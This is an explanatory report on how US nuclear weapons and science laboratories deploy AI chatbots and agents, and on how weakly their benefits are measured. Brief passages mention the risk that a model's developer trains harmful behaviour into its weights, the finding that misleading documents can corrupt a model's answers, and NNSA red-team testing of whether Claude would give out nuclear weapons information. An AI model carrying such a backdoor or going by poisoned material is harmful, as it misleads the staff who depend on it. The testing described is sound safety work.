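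A chatbot whose weights run on a computer with no internet connection can't send American data to China, so the obvious argument for the ban doesn't apply. The files could still contain malicious code, though a safe format largely removes that risk. The developer could also have trained harmful behavior into the weights, which is much harder to rule out. The department has allowed some exceptions to the ban. It let two of its national laboratories, which it did not identify, study DeepSeek under controls, and they found some potential benefits, according to FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs study DeepSeek*.

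Reflection AI may provide an American alternative. The company agreed in May 2026 to supply the department with models it can customize for its own data. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the company had not yet released a frontier open-weight model but planned to do so later that year.

### A cloud for Restricted Data

On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, that is allowed to process Secret/Restricted Data. It is the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for such data, which presumably means the approval covers all of NNSA's laboratories, plants and other sites. Top Secret information would have to stay on other systems. NNSA lists product development, digital engineering, simulation and data analysis among the permitted uses, and wants designers at the laboratories and staff at the production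 plants to use the same tools.

The cloud will also house NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a presidential initiative to speed up science with AI. These projects could include language models, but NNSA's announcement does not name a commercial assistant. Permission to process classified data in a cloud does not automatically cover every product the cloud company sells.

NNSA has run Claude in a top secret environment, which Anthropic prepared through its partnership with Amazon, to test whether the model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic reported that the testing, which began in April 2024, led to a filter that caught 94.8% of weapons queries in a trial on artificial conversations. The testing is not evidence that laboratory staff use Claude for classified work.

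### Capability, updates and control

Two models are known to run on the laboratories' classified networks, o3 and Llama 3.3 70B. For hard scientific questions, o3 is probably better because OpenAI trained it for long chains of reasoning, while Llama 3.3 70B is an ordinary chat model. The difference matters less for summarizing a report. The classified cloud could offer a stronger model than either, but only if NNSA approves a newer one for it.

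Open-weight models should be the quickest to update, since Livermore can download a new release without negotiating with anyone. This has worked on the unclassified side, where version 2.0 gave users several models to choose from, but the classified zone has lagged. In October 2025 Venezuela planned to add gpt-oss-120b there and double the processors to eight, but Livermore's documentation still lists one model and four processors. Cost may be part of the reason, since Venezuela had said in March that the processors are expensive. A classified cloud could spread that cost over many sites, and Amazon could install a new model once for all of them.

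OpenAI has the closest relationship with its users. Its agreement provides for "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security work and for advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. The laboratories get expert help, but the company also learns something about how they use the model and has some say in it. Whether those researchers can read staff prompts is not public. Meta has no comparable role at Livermore. Amazon helps run the cloud infrastructure, but a model's developer might never see how anyone uses the model there.

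A supplier can't remotely switch off a model whose weights are on a disconnected government computer. It can still stop sending updates, and OpenAI's agreement, whose terms are not public, might let the company demand the weights back. Doing secret work doesn't guarantee access either. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to one of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Livermore's access to Llama depends less on the supplier. If Meta stopped publishing new versions, the laboratory could keep running its existing copies for as long as the license and its own security officers allowed.

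## What staff use the tools for, and how well the benefits are shown

Announcements about the laboratories' assistants tend not to distinguish between a tool being available, staff using it, and it improving their work. Availability is easy to establish. The laboratories have published some figures on use, nearly all from Sandia, but almost no measurements of benefit.

When NNSA announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's models were running on Venado, Ian Buck, a vice president at the chip supplier Nvidia, called the supercomputer "a time machine for science". The launch showed that the machine worked, but it didn't show how scientists had benefited from using it.

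### How many people use them

Between its launch in May 2024 and October 2025, SandiaAI Chat had more than 15,200 individual users, with an average of 5,600 a week, and received nearly 4 million inquiries, according to Sandia Lab News (2025). In a typical week, then, about a third of Sandia's staff used the chatbot, making an average of roughly ten inquiries each, or two per working day.

The 15,200 users include everyone who has tried the tool even once, including people who have since left. Sandia National Laboratories earlier reported more than 10,000 users and said this was nearly everyone with a dedicated computer. Another 5,000 people have tried the chatbot since then, so either Sandia has hired or equipped many more people or the earlier claim was overstated.

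An average of ten inquiries per user could mean that most people ask three questions a week and a few ask hundreds. Inquiries also don't correspond to finished tasks, since someone who rewords a question five times because the answers are bad adds five to the total. Sandia has the prompts, so it could look into this. It planned to have data scientists analyze the usage data, which it said "could determine how much time and money the tool is saving". But the logs would show only what people asked, not how long the same work would have taken them without the chatbot. Sandia has not published the results. Its *AI and Computing*, a later list of accomplishments, says the chatbot has grown but gives no new usage figures.

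Much less is public about the other two laboratories. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the OpenAI model on Venado was immediately overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". In late 2026, Los Alamos reported that the laboratories' use of the models on Venado had increased, though the size of the increase is unclear. NNSA says the laboratories have hundreds of applications of OpenAI's models, but an application could be anything from a daily analysis to a single trial. The usual figure for Claude at Livermore, 10,000 people, is the number who were offered it.

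### Office work and document search

Many of the uses staff describe are ordinary office work. Ingrid Magoffe, a human resources specialist at Sandia, wrote in Sandia Lab News that the chatbot sorted more than 400 staff comments into themes and counted them. The comments came from one session of a project on removing barriers to innovation. She also uses the chatbot to trim her drafts, including the draft of that article, and to turn outlines into slides.

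The chatbot listed several of the comments more than once under the same theme, which distorted the analysis. Every duplicated comment was real, so a person skimming the list would have seen nothing odd. To catch the error reliably, someone has to compare the list with the 400 originals, which is a good part of the work the tool was supposed to save. Magoffe now advises colleagues to separate comments with bullets or quotation marks before uploading them, and to cross-check the results.

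Sandia's staff also use the chatbot to write clearer emails and polish their performance reviews. Usage spiked the day before the review forms were due in August 2024. Brian Sims, the project's technical lead, said his was the easiest form he had ever done, and extrapolated from it that the tool had saved Sandia "hours and hours of time". He may well be right, but this is one person's estimate, and he helped build the tool.

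Sandia's internal auditors developed Tadpole, a tool that searches documents for exact words and for passages with a similar meaning. The laboratory's business development group has since adopted it. Sandia says the tool has shortened process times but gives no figures, and it is not clear whether Tadpole uses a commercial language model.

In October 2025 some divisions were also testing a feature that lets SandiaAI Chat answer questions from the laboratory's own policies, with links to the official text. Project manager Mike Vigil explained to Sandia National Laboratories why the links matter: "Most people believe what generative AI tells them, and that's bad." The chatbot had been in use for some time, but its access to laboratory information was much newer, and most staff did not have that access at that time. Sandia's director, Laura McGill, has described it differently, saying employees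 have used the chatbot "for quite some time now with access to curated lab information", according to R&D World.

### Code and science

SandiaAI Chat can write programs in several common languages, including those its developers used to build it. Since the launch, users had most often requested direct access to the model from their own programs, but in October 2025 this was still only planned, so researchers had to copy code in and out of a chat window. At Livermore, LivAI and LLamaMe already offered such access.

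In one of the more inventive scientific uses at Sandia, fluid dynamics expert Stefan Domino tested a language model with questions it could not answer without certain specialized documents. He compared its answers before and after uploading the documents. This helped him find better ways to evaluate a separate model that the three laboratories are building together, and he also learned about how misleading documents can corrupt a model's answers. The work is finished and useful, but so far it has improved model testing, not weapons research.

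Livermore has been teaching staff to use agents, which can read files, write and run code, and operate other software. Nearly 100 students, mentors and staff attended a clinic there on July 10, 2026, alongside groups at seven other DOE sites, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic* (2026). Some tried OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

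Most of the Livermore group worked on X-ray scans of 3D-printed lattices, some of which had bent, broken or missing struts. Participants used agents to build a program that converts the scan into a usable format, separates the material from the background, and reconstructs the network of struts and the points where they meet. This was a good exercise for an agent because participants could find mistakes by comparing the reconstruction with the known answer, which is rarely available in real inspections.

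Participants mostly described what they hoped AI could do for their own research. Magi Yassa, who develops materials for 3D printing, has more than 1,000 electron microscope images from one project and thinks AI could help to classify them and pick out those that need a closer look. Irabiel Romero, a doctoral student working on power grids, said agents could eventually find the simulation files that matter so that he doesn't have to open every one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes two research projects that have gone further. One team's agents can install, troubleshoot and tune programs on supercomputers, which "could reduce time spent" on complex computing tasks. Another team's agents plan and build visualizations of unfamiliar data, and the team tested its system on visualization challenges from several fields.

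Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos for Vox in January 2026, found researchers increasingly using AI to suggest new compounds and materials to test. He also met chemists using AI to design targeted radiation treatments for cancer, and a physicist who uses it to run the laboratory's particle accelerator. Keating does not say that any of this work relied on OpenAI's model, and some of it may use specialized models the scientists built themselves.

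The ideas for weapons were further from practical use. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, asked whether AI could help develop a high explosive that is less likely to go off when dropped, or one made without toxic chemicals. Other researchers hoped for heat-resistant materials for fusion reactors. Los Alamos may have better results that it cannot publish, since Venado is on a classified network, but outsiders can't count any such results as evidence of benefits.

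### The million hours

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set out to save its staff a million hours, about 100 per employee. Spread over a year, that is roughly two hours a week for each employee, or the working time of some 500 full-time people. The laboratory reports that it reached the goal in fiscal year 2025, with "the return of 1 million hours to the workforce through process improvements".

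This is the largest benefit any of the three laboratories has reported, but Livermore does not credit it to AI. The laboratory made more than 40 improvements that year, in areas such as travel, shipping, hiring and training, and changes like these can save a lot of time without AI. Livermore reports that AI is now helping to expand the effort.

Livermore does not explain how it counted the hours either. Such totals usually come from multiplying an estimate of the minutes saved by the number of times people do the task, so a small error in the estimate becomes a large one in the total. If 40 improvements saved all of the million hours, each saved about 25,000 hours on average. For comparison, Livermore expects a change in procedures at the Superblock, its plutonium facility, to save about 5,300 staff hours a year. That change did not involve a chatbot and came from a review of which DOE requirements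 the laboratory could safely be exempted from.

Livermore could learn how much AI contributed by giving a tool to some groups a few months before others and comparing how long the same tasks took, including time spent on corrections. None of the laboratories has published such a comparison.

### Safety documents in 18 months

Livermore also aims to produce nuclear weapon safety documents in 18 months instead of three to five years. It is too early to judge whether it will meet this target, because a document begun in July 2025, when Livermore extended Claude to all staff, would not be due until January 2027.

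The laboratory is already using AI on a related document, the 1,400-page safety analysis for the Superblock. Staff are linking the analysis to related data so they can track and update it more easily. Livermore says this "will enable" more efficient work, so it is describing a future gain.

Fluent errors are most dangerous in this kind of writing. A language model can produce a wrong pressure limit in prose as confident as it would use for the right one, and other parts of the document may then rely on it. It can also leave out a hazard, which is harder to notice because there is no false sentence to find. An engineer who writes a section by hand also makes mistakes, but has usually had to think about the hazard to describe it.

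The usual reply is that experts check every output, which is a good answer if they have time to do it properly. Organizers of the July clinic told participants that agents require careful review and clear validation of their results, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes its experimental agents as working under human guidance. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a page critically, a 1,400-page document would take about 230 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. If the reviewer also traces each page's figures back to the original calculations, at an hour a page, the review would take about eight months. Several people can share the work, but the total hours they spend must still be subtracted from any time the tools save.

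The benefit of faster drafting depends on how much of the three to five years is spent writing. To reach 18 months, Livermore has to cut a three-year schedule by half or a five-year one by 70 percent. If writing takes only a third of the time, and analysis, review and approval take the rest, even an instant draft would leave the laboratory well short of its target.

AI seems better suited to finding every passage that a change might affect. An engineer who replaces a valve could ask for all the pages that mention it and quickly dismiss the irrelevant ones. The engineer would still need another method, such as an ordinary word search, to find any pages the tool missed.

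### Early evidence from Argonne

The most careful study of staff use at a national laboratory is from Argonne, which belongs to DOE's Office of Science, not NNSA. In *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025) examined the first eight months of Argo, a private chatbot that the laboratory released in January 2024. They analyzed usage records for the whole laboratory, surveyed 66 employees and interviewed 22 of them for half an hour each.

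Fewer than 10 percent of Argonne's employees used Argo in any month, though the number of monthly users nearly tripled between February and August. Among survey respondents, 94 percent had some familiarity with language models, but only 29 percent agreed that the models had become essential to their work. Nearly 60 percent had at least tried them for summarizing literature, editing text, writing code or formatting. Argonne National Laboratory's *How generative artificial intelligence is changing work at a national laboratory* (2025) reports that staff mostly used the models for tasks whose results they could easily check.

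One safety specialist with no formal training in software had to work with programs whose input format dated from the 1960s. With a language model's help, he took a couple of days to build an application that runs his morning instrument checks. He said he could never have written the code without spending a lot of time on it. This is probably the clearest benefit in the study, because he could not have done the task before, but it is his own account.

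Respondents' most common concern was reliability, which 44 percent raised, while 21 percent worried about people relying too much on the tools. Those who felt they understood the models worried mainly about their colleagues. One respondent had seen "very smart researchers" use a model as a search engine to verify facts.

Wagman and colleagues did not measure time saved or the quality of anyone's work. The respondents were mostly early adopters who volunteered from a staff of several thousand, and Dearing works on Argonne's AI tools. Argo also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far weaker model than those the weapons laboratories offer now, so some of the complaints about invented citations and poor summaries would be less common today. Misplaced trust in unchecked output might be a worse problem, since people get less practice at spotting errors when a model is usually right.

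Some employees preferred the public ChatGPT because Argo's model was weaker, though they said they were careful about what they typed. Among respondents, 82 percent had tried ChatGPT and 67 percent had tried Argo. Staff with a poor official chatbot may take their questions elsewhere, which is a good reason for a weapons laboratory to keep its approved tools up to date, whether or not they save time.

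A third of Sandia's staff use the tools each week, a far higher rate than Argonne's, and better models are probably part of the reason. But the figures come from different laboratories at different times, and heavier use does not necessarily mean greater benefit. Wagman and colleagues cite several studies of other workplaces in which AI raised productivity more for less skilled workers, so the gains may be smaller at the laboratories, which employ many experts.

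### Training and jobs

The directors talk mostly about their laboratories' missions. In January 2025, Thom Mason of Los Alamos presented the agreement with OpenAI as a response to threats that were becoming "more complex and more pressing", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, says that AI is changing how science is done and that her laboratory is "driving toward these benefits" while deploying the tools responsibly, which suggests that many of the benefits are still ahead.

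People who work more closely with the tools talk more about training. Jason Bernstein, the data scientist who led Livermore's clinic, said many people hear that AI can solve their problems faster "but they don't know how to accomplish this". In late fiscal 2024, Livermore began a campaign to get staff using AI in their daily work. The campaign included the March 2025 event where employees tried out models. Sandia has a website with guidance and courses. At Argonne, almost 1,600 employees had attended training by 2025, though attendance doesn't show whether people learned to spot a wrong answer.

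Kristen Ellis, a senior official in DOE's science office, told the July clinic that AI would not replace scientists, and that those who worked well with it would have "extraordinary advantages". Most managers in the Argonne study expected to hire for different skills but not to hire fewer people. One thought he might need slightly fewer scientists to run instruments and more people who could adapt language models. But an IT worker at Argonne expected the tools to put people out of work, especially older colleagues who did not want to learn them.

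Junior scientists may be affected first, because they have traditionally learned by doing routine work for senior colleagues, and AI can now do some of it. One Argonne scientist compared having a model write his programs to "having a free junior scientist" whom his group could not have afforded to hire. At Los Alamos, Grider hopes to "get out of the code business". Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the National Security AI Office, told Vox that the laboratory needs to be deliberate about how it trains the next generation. Training is particularly important at the weapons laboratories because they rely on experts to check what the models write, and those experts must first learn to do the work themselves.
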